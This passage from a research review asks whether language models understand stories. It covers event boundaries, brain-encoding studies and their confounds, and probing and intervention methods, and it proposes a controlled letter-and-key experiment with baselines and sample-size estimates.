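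The comparison with chance is better evidence because it keeps the number of boundaries fixed. GPT-3 seems to have shared about nine of its 23 boundaries with the consensus from the first listening, compared with the four to five expected from random placement. The probability GPT-3 gave to a new line also correlated with the share of people pressing the button. The correlation was 0.31 to 0.37 for "Pieman" but only about 0.1 for a 30-minute story.

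Prediction may explain part of this agreement. According to one psychological theory, people perceive a new event when their predictions about the current one begin to fail. Michelmann and colleagues cite two studies in which models' prediction errors correlated with the event boundaries people perceived. But a model could treat "The next morning" as a boundary without any record of what happened the day before, and their study has no baseline that uses only such phrases.

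*Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments* (2025) used nearly the same prompt with GPT-4 and Llama 3, so it too tests what models write rather than their hidden states. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) examined the hidden states of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B as it processed stories. The states changed most from one word to the next just after a sentence boundary, where the upcoming word was also hardest to predict.

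But most sentence boundaries are not event boundaries. Because Michelmann and colleagues assigned every button press to a gap between sentences, a model whose states changed sharply at every full stop would appear to detect every event. A test for events would have to compare the model's states at the sentence boundaries that people mark with its states at the ones they ignore.

### Predicting brain activity from hidden states

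An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from a description of what a person is reading or hearing. In *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment*, Aw and Toneva (2022) used functional MRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of the first Harry Potter novel, one word every half second. Functional MRI measures changes in blood flow that follow brain activity. The scanner took an image every two seconds and divided each brain into 25,000 to 31,000 small volumes called voxels.

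The method has six steps:

1. Give the language model each of the chapter's 5,176 words, along with up to 1,000 words of preceding text, and save the hidden state at the word.
2. Reduce each hidden state to the ten numbers that capture most of the variation between words.
3. Average these numbers over the four words shown during each scan.
4. Join the averages from the previous four scans into a list of 40 numbers, because blood flow peaks about six seconds after a word appears.
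5. Fit a regression for each voxel on three-quarters of the chapter.
6. Predict the voxel's activity for the remaining quarter, and compare the prediction with the recording.

The regression in step 5 chooses a list of weights w that minimises

Σ (y − w · x)² + λ‖w‖²

Here y is the voxel's activity in one scan, x is the list of 40 numbers for that scan, and the sum runs over the scans. The second term discourages large weights, so that the regression doesn't fit noise. Aw and Toneva's main score is how often one can use the predictions to identify which of two 40-second stretches of text a person was reading, with chance at 50 percent.

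Researchers compared four language models with versions of the same models that were further trained to summarise chapters of novels. The chapters averaged over 5,000 words and the summaries about 500. All four summarising models predicted brain activity significantly better than the originals. With 500 words of context, the summarising models' best layers scored about 60 percent, close to the 61 percent the researchers got by predicting one reader's brain activity from another's.

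Aw and Toneva plot the average gain but don't give a number. It has to be small, because even the best scores are only ten points above chance, and the original models presumably scored above chance too.

The gain appeared only when the models had at least 20 words of context, which suggests that it depends on more than single words. Next-word prediction improved in only one of the four models, so better prediction alone does not explain the gain. The gain was also not a general effect of learning to summarise, because training one of the models on news articles instead did not help.

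As another control, Aw and Toneva trained the four models on the same novels with an ordinary language modelling objective. In two of the four, this improved the match with brain activity about as much as learning to summarise did. They object that these versions also became better at predicting words, which may improve the match for a different reason. Still, more exposure to novels is enough to explain the improvement in those two models.

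### Characters and longer contexts

To see what the models had gained, Aw and Toneva used existing labels for words in the chapter that name characters, express emotions or describe movement. They selected 160 scans for each category and measured how well the predictions correlated with the recordings. The correlation was highest for characters. Training on summaries raised it for all three categories, and most for characters. This held when they balanced the number of scans used to fit the regression.

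They conclude that the models learned richer representations of characters. The labels give only limited support for this, because they record where a name such as "Draco" appears, not what the reader knows about him. A name may also signal that someone is about to speak or that the scene has changed. A stronger test would compare scenes where the same name appears but the reader's view of the character has changed.

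The match with brain activity stopped improving at about 500 words of context, although two of the models can process over 16,000 tokens. Earlier models had peaked at around 50 words. *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* found a similar pattern in conversation, where the match rose and then fell as the context grew longer. Five hundred words is less than half of "Pieman", so these results are about the most recent page or so of a story rather than its whole plot. The limit may also come from the recordings, since facts from an earlier chapter probably affect brain activity only slightly at most words.

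### What simple features can explain

A language model's hidden states contain information about many things besides the story, and any of them could predict brain activity. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) looked for the simplest features that could predict it. They reanalysed three datasets from an influential 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, which had reported that GPT2-XL could account for all the explainable brain activity in one of the datasets.

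The first problem was how the earlier study had divided its data. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring scans look alike. If researchers assign sentences to training and test sets at random, a regression can do well using only information about which sentences came from the same passage. Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that contained no language and only marked which moments were close together. On the main dataset, in which people read passages of three or four sentences, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did when the data were divided at random.

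They then held out whole passages, which removes this shortcut, and measured how much of GPT2-XL's success simpler features could explain:

Ω = 1 − (R²(simple + model) − R²(simple)) / R²(model)

R² is the share of variation in brain activity that a set of features predicts. Suppose GPT2-XL alone predicts 3.2 percent of the variation, the simple features alone predict 3.0 percent, and both together predict 3.6 percent. GPT2-XL adds 0.6 points to the simple features' 3.0, so the simple features account for 1 − 0.6/3.2, or 81 percent, of the variation it predicts. The table gives the actual results for the two experiments in the passage dataset.

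| Features | Experiment 1 (%) | Experiment 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39.1 | 60.7 |
| Adding a fixed vector for each word | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| Adding the sense of each word | 86.2 | 92.5 |
| Adding sentence structure | 89.9 | 97.8 |

Most of the match therefore requires no record of how one sentence relates to the next. This seriously weakens the inference that a model whose states predict brain activity understands the story as the reader does. When someone reads that Ben moved the letter to his coat, their brain and a model might both respond to a concrete noun near the end of a sentence. The model's states would then help predict the scan even if the reader noticed that the letter was no longer in the desk and the model did not represent this.

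The passages are too short to have much plot, though, so they are a poor test of whether plot contributes to the match. In one of the other datasets, five people listened to eight stories. When Feghhi and colleagues held out whole stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance, so there was no match for simple features to explain. A later analysis, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), found a match on this dataset that was statistically significant across the five listeners. It also found that context-sensitive models consistently predicted brain activity better than fixed word vectors on all three datasets.

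### How far the objection reaches

Hadidi and colleagues say explicitly that their paper is not a blanket critique, and a practice accepted in one group of studies doesn't discredit the rest. *Open reviews* (2025), which contains a detailed review of an earlier draft, lists many studies that held out continuous stretches of text and notes that the three datasets are small and rather unusual. In the reanalysis, models that were better at predicting words no longer matched the brain better, but other researchers had found that link in recordings of about 100 people and in people who each heard five hours of stories.

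Aw and Toneva's study avoids the worst of these problems. They held out a continuous quarter of the chapter each time and discarded scans near the edges. Each word appeared for half a second, so the word rate was constant. They compared two versions of the same model on the same text, so sentence position and length were identical for both.

Simple features could still matter indirectly. The regression uses only ten numbers per word, and further training may change which information dominates them. For example, if sentence position became more prominent, the match could improve without any richer representation of the story. Adding position and fixed word vectors to both regressions would test this.

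Other recent results are mixed. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations between models and brain recordings appear only with models trained on human language, so the transformer design alone can't explain them. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models matched brain recordings of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But its analysis suggests that this match is weak evidence on whether brains and models use the same computations, and may mainly reflect word meanings.

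Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied much stricter controls, including features from text with shuffled words, and none of the 146 final comparisons passed. That result is hard to interpret for one of the three main datasets, recordings of people listening to a podcast, because one listener's brain activity also failed Jia's test of similarity to another's.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to match brain recordings poorly while trying to preserve their ability to model language. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models that kept the match. The information that predicts brain activity therefore seems useful to the models, although it could be information about words and grammar rather than narrative structure. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that GPT-2 XL was worst at predicting brain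 responses to story passages involving social and emotional understanding or physical common sense, and that training on these subjects improved the match.

### The same words with a different meaning

A better way to separate interpretation from wording is to keep the words the same and change what the listener takes them to mean. Sava-Segal, Grall and Finn (2026), in *Narrative “twist” shifts within-individual neural representations of dissociable story features*, did this with an 18-minute audio drama. At first, Steve comes across as a bad-tempered customer shopping for a dress, and Lucy as a friendly but pushy shopkeeper. Halfway through, listeners learn that Steve is trying to survive an apocalypse and that Lucy is a robot working against him.

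Thirty-six people heard the whole drama twice in a brain scanner. The first half means something different the second time, because the listeners now know what Lucy is. The second half means much the same both times, so it serves as a control for the effects of hearing something again. For each brain region, the researchers compared the pattern of activity at the same moment in the two listenings:

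shift = 1 − r

Here r is the correlation between the two patterns, so a larger shift means the brain's responses differed more. As predicted, shifts were larger before the twist than after it. The average difference across the cortex was only 0.01, but it was clearer in regions that combine information over long periods. The primary auditory cortex showed no significant change.

This design addresses Feghhi and colleagues' objection. Sentence length, sentence position and the words themselves are identical in the two listenings, so none of them can explain a difference in the responses. People might still respond differently to the start of any story when they hear it again. Sava-Segal and colleagues checked this with recordings of people who heard a story without a twist more than once, and found little sign of a similar pattern.

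The researchers also examined moments within the first half that listeners said they had reinterpreted most. One was Lucy's remark that Steve is skinny, which seems to be about how a dress fits but turns out to be a sign that he is starving. Shifts were larger at five of these moments than at five nearby moments of the same length, mainly in the temporal lobes. To track how listeners' views of the characters changed, the researchers used brain activity during Lucy's last lines in the first listening as a template for the final view of her, and did the same for Steve. In several regions, activity during a character's lines grew more like that character's template over the first listening, and already resembled it at the start of the second.

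The main limitation is that everyone heard the same drama, so some of the results may be specific to it. A group who knew the twist from the beginning would be a useful comparison, because their interpretation of the first half should not change between listenings.

Sava-Segal and colleagues tested only people, so their results are not evidence that language models reinterpret stories in the same way. Testing a left-to-right model would also require putting the text in the same input twice, because the twist cannot change the hidden states at earlier words. The model could then predict much of the second copy by copying from the first, which would change its states throughout the story. The half after the twist would be an essential control, because the model could copy that half just as easily although its interpretation had not changed.

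## Experimental designs that could separate understanding from fluent wording

Many results on language models and stories are ambiguous for the same reason: two explanations of what the model does predict the same result. For example, a probe that tells a contradictory story from a coherent one may have found the contradiction, or only some strongly worded phrases. A better experiment starts from explanations that disagree and looks for a case where their predictions differ. Three are worth separating:

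1. The wording hypothesis: the model relies on words, phrases and stock associations. It writes that Ana can't find the letter because stories about missing letters often go that way.
2. The facts hypothesis: the model also tracks or looks up separate facts and beliefs, such as that Ben has the letter and that Ana thinks it is in the desk. It doesn't represent how events bear on one another.
3. The structure hypothesis: the model also represents how the events of the whole story are connected. Ben's act is the reason Ana's search fails, and the failed search gives her a reason to confront him.

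Each hypothesis includes the abilities in the one before it, so evidence that a model uses wording cues doesn't count against the hypothesis that it also represents narrative structure. A model may also use structure in one story and wording in another, so any result applies only to stories like the ones tested.

| Design | Wording predicts | Facts predicts | Structure predicts | Run so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
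| Same events in new words and order, against different events in similar words | Similar words are treated alike | Facts survive rewording, but links between events do not | Links survive too | Partly, on stories |
| Story rules that contradict common knowledge | Common knowledge wins | The rule changes the fact it names | The rule also changes later events | On reasoning problems, barely on stories |
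| Training from scratch on stories with planted structure | Failure on new structures | Right facts, wrong distant consequences | Success on new structures | On maths problems |
| Moving an event's role between unrelated stories | No change, or foreign words appear | No change | The plot turns, with the same characters and objects | On abstract patterns and code |
| Using a wrong internal state to predict a mistake | Mistakes follow familiar phrases | Mistakes about a fact follow a wrong record of it | Mistakes about the plot follow a wrong record of a link | On maths problems |

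### The same events in different words

Psychologists who study analogy have long distinguished stories that share characters and settings from stories that share a pattern of events. *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) turns this distinction into a test with about 1,100 items. The model reads a story and picks which of two others is analogous to it. The analogous story and the distractor can each be similar to the original in surface detail or different from it, which gives four combinations. Without worked examples, GPT-4 scored below chance when the analogous story differed from the original in surface detail.

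Newer models do much better. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) used the same stories in a ranking task. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached a mean average precision of about 0.82. Llama models with one to eight billion parameters reached about 0.35, whether the researchers prompted them or probed their hidden states. When prompted, the Llama models ranked an analogous story above an unrelated one only 45 to 49 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Outsiders can't examine the hidden states of the two models that did well.

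An analogy is also looser than the same story retold. Two stories can share the moral "no pain, no gain" and have no event in common. In *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience*, Sterner, Lascarides and Keller (2026) built story pairs that are closer to what the design needs. They had GPT-4.1 mini expand a five-sentence story and then condense the result into five new sentences, which gives a "twin" with the same plot in different words. For each story they also generated a distractor that changes the main event and keeps the rest similar. They used 20,000 such sets to train a model that finds the most important sentence in a story, but similar sets could test what an existing language model represents.

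An experiment needs to include all four combinations of similar or different wording with similar or different plot. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, trained linear probes to tell whether a pair of stories was analogous or only similar in wording. Accuracy averaged 82.9 percent in layers 20 to 30. But the stories that were only similar in wording shared many nouns with the original, and the analogous stories shared very few, so a probe that detected repeated nouns could have done well without information about plot. Adding analogous stories that share nouns, and unrelated stories that don't, would remove this shortcut.

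Tests of event order also need to control for the order in which the text tells the events. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all four models were less accurate about which of two events came first when the text reported them in reverse. GPT-6-Luna, for instance, fell from 43.6 to 28.2 percent. In three of the models, about three-quarters of the errors on reversed pairs followed the telling order, as they would if the models mistook it for event order. But the effect of telling order was no longer significant in any model after the analysis controlled for the distance between the sentences and for the correct answer. The order in which the question listed the events also affected the results, especially for Gemini.

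*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) rotated four people through every position in a text. It found that when a model answered a question about one of them, its hidden state depended on whether that person's fact came first, second, third or fourth, and not on who the person was. A probe trained on stories that always introduce Ana before Ben could therefore appear to detect Ana when it is only detecting the first person mentioned.

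Very small changes of wording can also change a story's structure. In the stories in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025), a surprising event has two possible causes. Readers are more likely to consider the earlier one the cause when its verb describes an ongoing action, such as "was washing", rather than a finished one. Almost every word stays the same, so a difference in the model's internal states would be hard to attribute to vocabulary.

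### Rules that contradict common knowledge

Suppose that in Ana's town, any letter someone has moved returns to its old place when the church clock strikes. Ben takes the letter from the desk at half past eleven, the clock strikes noon, and Ana opens the desk. A model that relies on familiar plots will say the letter is gone, while one that tracks facts can apply the rule and answer "in the desk". A model that represents the structure should also continue the story differently, since Ana now has no reason to be upset and Ben will reach into his coat and find nothing.

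Researchers have mostly run this kind of test on reasoning problems. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that models generally struggled to combine a counterfactual premise with what they already knew, and often used only their stored knowledge. Further training to fix this often damaged that knowledge. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) notes that how much models fall back on stored knowledge depends on how coherent and reliable the conflicting text seems, so a model may handle a well-told fantasy better than a bare false premise. Stronger models released since then may also do better.

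*SynthWorlds* (2025) offers a way to measure the reliance. It describes two parallel worlds, one with real people and places and one with invented ones, and compares performance on matching tasks:

knowledge advantage = P(real) − P(invented)

A model's stored knowledge doesn't help it with invented names, but the names don't contradict that knowledge. A clock that moves letters is a harder test because the model can draw on a familiar answer that is wrong in this case.

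Experiments that could separate understanding from fluent wording in stories are at an early stage. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that small GPT-2-type models can generate counterfactual stories, but those models were not trained on natural language.

### Stories with planted structure

No one knows exactly which stories a commercial model was trained on. Researchers who train a model from scratch do know, and they can also decide on the narrative structure before they write any text. They could draw graphs of causes and effects. In one, Ana fails to find a letter because Ben took it, and her failed search causes a quarrel. A program would then turn each graph into sentences, using many wordings and telling orders, and the researchers would keep some graphs out of the training data.

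In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a program to generate school maths problems. The program drew a graph of quantities that depend on one another, wrote a sentence for each, and shuffled the sentences. A small GPT-2-type model trained on these problems solved 99 percent of new ones of the same kind. It also solved problems with longer solutions than any in its training data. The harder set of problems had at least 90 trillion solution templates, far too many for the model to memorise.

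Their probes showed that the model's states indicated which quantities it would need before it wrote anything. Even before the model received the question, its states also encoded with good accuracy which quantities depended on which, including dependencies the answer didn't require. In the boxes task, by contrast, CodeLlama seemed to gather facts only once the relevant box had been specified. If a model trained on planted stories also encoded causes before receiving a question, including causes the answer didn't require, that would be good evidence for the structure hypothesis.

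*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) presents two million simple stories in English and two million in Japanese, along with models trained on them. The stories are only partly suitable because the prompts used to generate them control general characteristics but can't guarantee which event causes which. Researchers would need a stricter generator.

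Results from such a model would reveal little about what Llama or Claude learned from ordinary books.

### Moving a role from one story to another

If a model represents the part an event plays in a plot, that representation should also work in a story with different characters and objects. Researchers could test this by copying the representation from a story about a garden into Ana's story. Nobody appears to have done this with narratives, but the separate steps have precedents.

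*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) copied activity between prompts containing abstract patterns of tokens to separate the effect of a token's role in the pattern from the effect of the token itself. It found different attention heads for different stages of processing. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) looked for the same mechanism in its own model. Three heads in the first layer turned tokens into something like abstract symbols, based on each token's relations to other tokens.

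*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) describes a stricter version for code. To change which function a model writes in one programming language, the researchers compute the change entirely from examples in other languages. A similar experiment for stories would compute the difference between "an act that spoils someone's plan" and "an act that doesn't" from many plots, none of them about letters, and apply the result to Ana's story.

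Researchers would still need to check a successful swap across many stories. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) points out that an intervention can change a model's behaviour, including on new examples, but not work the same way in a different format.

### Mistakes that follow from a wrong record

Harding's criterion of misrepresentation requires a wrong internal state that explains a wrong answer. Ye and colleagues found such cases in maths, where probes explained systematic errors and could sometimes predict them before the model began answering. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained one probe to predict the model's answer and another to predict the correct one. Error detectors built on such probes were 80 to 90 percent accurate in later layers.

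If a model gives a wrong answer but a probe can still find the correct one in its activations, the model contained the information but didn't use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested a model that had to choose among about 50 values. On trials where it chose the wrong value, a probe on its last layer recovered the right one 73.9 percent of the time.

A story test needs several possible wrong answers. Suppose a letter could be in the desk, the coat, a drawer or a tin, and is in the coat. If the probe reading is "drawer" before the question and the model then answers "drawer", the model's wrong record of the location probably explains its answer. When both are wrong, they would match by chance about a third of the time. If the probe reading is "coat" and the model answers "drawer", something went wrong after the probe reading. With only two places, there is only one possible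 wrong answer, so a match is much less informative.

The pattern of mistakes can also indicate the mechanism. When Tang and colleagues altered the record for one object, the model became more likely to name objects mentioned near it in the text, and the effect faded with distance. This suggests that a mechanism based on position competes with the one that tracks the objects.

### Before the Choice

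A probe can also compute an answer that the model never represented. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) built a framework around this problem for options a model does not choose. If a model writes that Ana confronts Ben, the text can't show whether the model also represented a version in which she says nothing.

Sion separates three claims: a hidden state contains information about a possible future, the model carries out some computation that builds this information, and the information affects the choice. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others. The framework proposes four comparisons:

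1. Change the option the model did not choose while its choice stays the same.
2. Compare the probe with simpler ways of reconstructing the answer.
3. Change how much searching the task requires and look for matching changes inside the model.
4. Alter the representation of a possible future and see whether the choice changes.

Sion has so far tried only the first two, using Google's Gemma-4-31B-it and small mazes described in text. The model chose path A or path B, and a probe had to pick out a step on the path the model didn't choose from six candidates. The probe scored only if it was right for both mazes in a matched pair. Guessing would achieve this 2.8 percent of the time. The table shows the results for 293 pairs.

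| Source of the answer | Right in both versions (%) |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 2.0 |
| Average of the prompt's word vectors | 0.0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled answers | 2.0 |
| Probes for other steps, then elimination | About 2 |
| Seven features of the text, plus the model's choice | 19.5 |

The most important baseline, in the last row, uses no hidden states and doesn't trace the path, yet it did far better than the probe. Even a successful probe would have been unconvincing unless it beat this score. An earlier version of the task was even easier to solve without tracing the path, because the correct answer was always the place with the lowest reward printed in the prompt.

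The probe's failure didn't show that the model lacked the information, because the probe also failed to identify labels that the prompt stated outright. An improved probe got 68.8 percent of pairs right on development data, but it could have used a shortcut. Only two places lay at the relevant distance, one on each path, and a control that found the place on the chosen path and picked the other scored 81.8 percent.

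Sion then built pairs of mazes in which two places on the unchosen path swap roles, while the model's choice and its states for the two place names stay the same. A decoder that sees only that choice and those states must give the same answer for both mazes in a pair, so it can't score above 50 percent. The probe passed two sensitivity checks, scoring 88.6 and 75.6 percent, but on the unchosen path it scored 52.1 percent, no better than chance. This is a small, exploratory result from one model, and Sion doesn't claim to have validated the framework.

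The elimination problem applies to stories about false beliefs. If the letter can only be in the desk or the coat, and Ana is wrong about which, a probe that detects where she thinks it is can output the other place as its true location.

### How reliable interventions are

Interventions have their own weaknesses. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured two of them. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention changes the property it targets. Selectivity is how little it changes other properties. (This differs from selectivity in a control task, which compares two accuracies.) Reliability combines them:

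R = 2CS / (C + S)

Here C is completeness and S is selectivity. This average is low if either is low, so an intervention that changes nothing scores low despite its high selectivity.

To measure C and S, Canby and colleagues trained separate "validation" probes on text they had not used to build the interventions. The task was subject-verb agreement. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", BERT should choose "locks" because "boy" is singular. The interventions targeted the subject's grammatical number, and the validation probes checked whether the number of the other noun, "keys", stayed the same. The table gives the best setting for four of the six methods in BERT's last layer.

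| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, sets the opposite value (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Nonlinear, sets the opposite value (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Linear, erases the property (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Linear, erases the property (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and the linear method did best in layers 10 to 12. But methods that set a feature to its opposite value consistently worked better than methods that erased it. Canby and colleagues suggest this is because the subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so an erased state matches no possible input. It is equally hard to say what a model's state should be for a letter in a story that has no location.

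For stories, this favours changing "desk" to "coat" over deleting the location, although Harding's test for use relies on deletion. The exact figures may not carry over, because the study covers one old model and two properties with two values each. The validation probes may also misclassify states unlike any they were trained on.

Intervention experiments also benefit from a reference effect and a positive control. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) warns that training a partial swap of the model's state to have a large effect can inflate the measured effect, and uses a swap of the whole state as the reference. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes a positive control, a direction along which the model's own answers vary. If pushing along that direction doesn't change the answer either, a failed intervention on the property of interest is weak evidence about that property.

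### The letter story as an experiment

The original letter story is hard to use as it stands, because its plot goes along with particular words. A second object fixes this:

> The desk held a letter and a key. While Ana was out, Ben took the letter and left the key. Ana came back for the letter, not the key. She hung up her hat and opened the desk.

Exchanging "letter" and "key" in the second sentence, the third, or both gives four versions. All four contain exactly the same words.

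| | Ana wants the letter | Ana wants the key |
|---|---|---|
| Ben takes the letter | Search fails | Search succeeds |
| Ben takes the key | Search succeeds | Search fails |

The target property is whether Ben's act makes Ana's search fail. Neither what Ben took nor what Ana wants helps predict this on its own. This link between two events is about the smallest piece of structure a story can have, so a model could represent it and still fail to follow the plot of a novel.

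The researchers would then reword each version and tell its events in reverse order, for example: "Ana needed the letter from the desk and had no use for the key. An hour before, in her absence, Ben had pocketed the letter without touching the key." They would also write several hundred other stories with the same pattern but different people, places and objects.

A linear probe reads the hidden state at "hat", before the outcome matters, and again at the end of the last sentence. The last sentence is the same in every version and comes after both events, whichever is told first. The researchers train the probe on some stories and wordings and test it on others. As in the stories about Noor's milk pitcher, a linear probe could score at most 75 percent using separate signals for the two facts, here what Ben took and what Ana wants. A higher score requires a signal that combines them. If the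 probe succeeds only at the end, the model probably computes the link when it is needed.

The probe also has to beat these baselines:

- A classifier that counts words, which can't exceed 50 percent on the four versions above.
- A classifier that uses word order. It could learn that the search fails when the same noun follows "took" and "for". That rule works perfectly for the wording above, so the test set needs wordings where it breaks down, such as calling the letter "her sister's news".
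- The same probe on an untrained model, whose layers may combine the two facts by accident.
- The text features plus the model's own answer, as in Sion's study.

The model's states contain no more information than the text, so a probe of those states can be fairly compared only with classifiers restricted to wording, and what counts as wording is a matter of judgement. Researchers should also choose the probe in advance, because Liu got very different scores from the same hidden states depending on the decoder.

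The intervention uses an unrelated story in which Lena borrows a spade from Omar's shed but leaves the rake, so Omar finds the rake when he comes home for it. The researchers copy the model's middle-layer state at the end of this story into the version of Ana's story in which her search fails. If that state carries the link, the model should now write that Ana finds the letter. Omar's story contains no letter, so the model would have to look up the object in Ana's story, much as a swapped state made a model answer "beer" in the belief experiments.

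Copying the state from a version in which Omar's search also fails should change nothing. Another control copies it from a story that is about to end well for some other reason. If Ana also finds the letter after that swap, the state carried only a signal for good news. After a swap, the model should still output that Ben took the letter, and validation probes should show that fact unchanged.

| Test | Wording | Facts | Structure |
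|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on new wordings | About 50% | Up to 75% | Above 75% |
| Probe with events told in reverse | About 50% | Up to 75% | Above 75% |
| "What did Ben take?", in new wordings | Often wrong | Right | Right |
| What Ana finds in the desk | Same outcome in all four versions | Right in at most three | Right in all four |
| State copied from Omar's successful search | No change, or a rake appears | No change | Ana finds the letter |
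| State copied from Omar's failed search | No change, or a rake appears | No change | No change |

Mixed results are quite likely. If the model wrote the right outcome in all four versions but the swap had no effect, the model might store the link at another word or spread it over several words.

### How many stories it takes

With n independent stories, a probe that only guesses will usually score within this range:

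50 ± 100 × 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

On a two-choice test with 50 stories, 95 percent of scores from guessing fall within about 14 percentage points of 50 percent, so a score of 63 percent could easily be luck. With 400 stories, they fall within about 5 points.

The more important comparison is with 75 percent. A probe whose true accuracy is 75 percent could score as high as 87 percent with 50 stories, but would rarely score above 79 percent with 400. The researchers would need about 560 stories to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 80 percent from one of 75 percent.

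The stories have to be independent. Four versions of the letter story in ten wordings each make 40 texts, but they count as one story, because a probe that handles one well will probably handle the others well too. Scoring matched pairs can also make a guessing probe look informed. Sion first assumed that such a probe would get both mazes in a pair right 25 percent of the time. But the correct answer switches between the two mazes, so a probe that always gives opposite answers will get both right half the time. In simulations, a probe like this passed Sion's original test every time without any real information. Sion then switched to scoring each maze separately and averaging over related mazes.

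The baseline is uncertain as well. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to look for signs that a model had trained on a test, and corrected the scores for differences in the wording of the texts. The correction varied more than the chance results it was tested against. When Braun allowed for that, the p-value of the study's one significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A small advantage over a text-only baseline in the letter experiment could disappear in the same way.

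### What depends on the word "understanding"

Someone could object that these experiments wouldn't settle whether the model understands the story, because two people could agree on every result in the table and still disagree about what "understands" means.

The objection is right about the word, but the three hypotheses don't use it. Experiments can test whether a hidden state carries the link between Ben's act and Ana's search, whether the model uses that link, whether the link survives rewording, whether a wrong record leads to a particular mistake, and whether a model can learn all this from prose alone. These experiments could also refute the claim that models only match patterns of wording.

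Other parts of the question depend on how we define understanding. On Bender and Koller's account, understanding requires a relation to intentions outside the text, so even a perfect result for the structure hypothesis would not establish it. Experiments also can't settle whether understanding requires conscious experience, whether looking up the letter's location when needed counts as keeping track of it, or how many errors are too many. People also forget details of a novel, and we still say they understood the novel.

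Experiments are still needed after choosing a definition of understanding. If understanding means representing the links between events, the letter experiment tests a small part of it. If it means following a novel as well as an attentive reader does, the test has to be much longer and include human readers.

When we say that a person understood a story, we expect them to be able to retell it in other words, notice a contradiction, explain why someone acted, and guess what might happen next. A language model may have some of these abilities without the others. Researchers could test this by measuring all of them on the same stories and checking whether models that represent the link between Ben and Ana are also better at these tasks.
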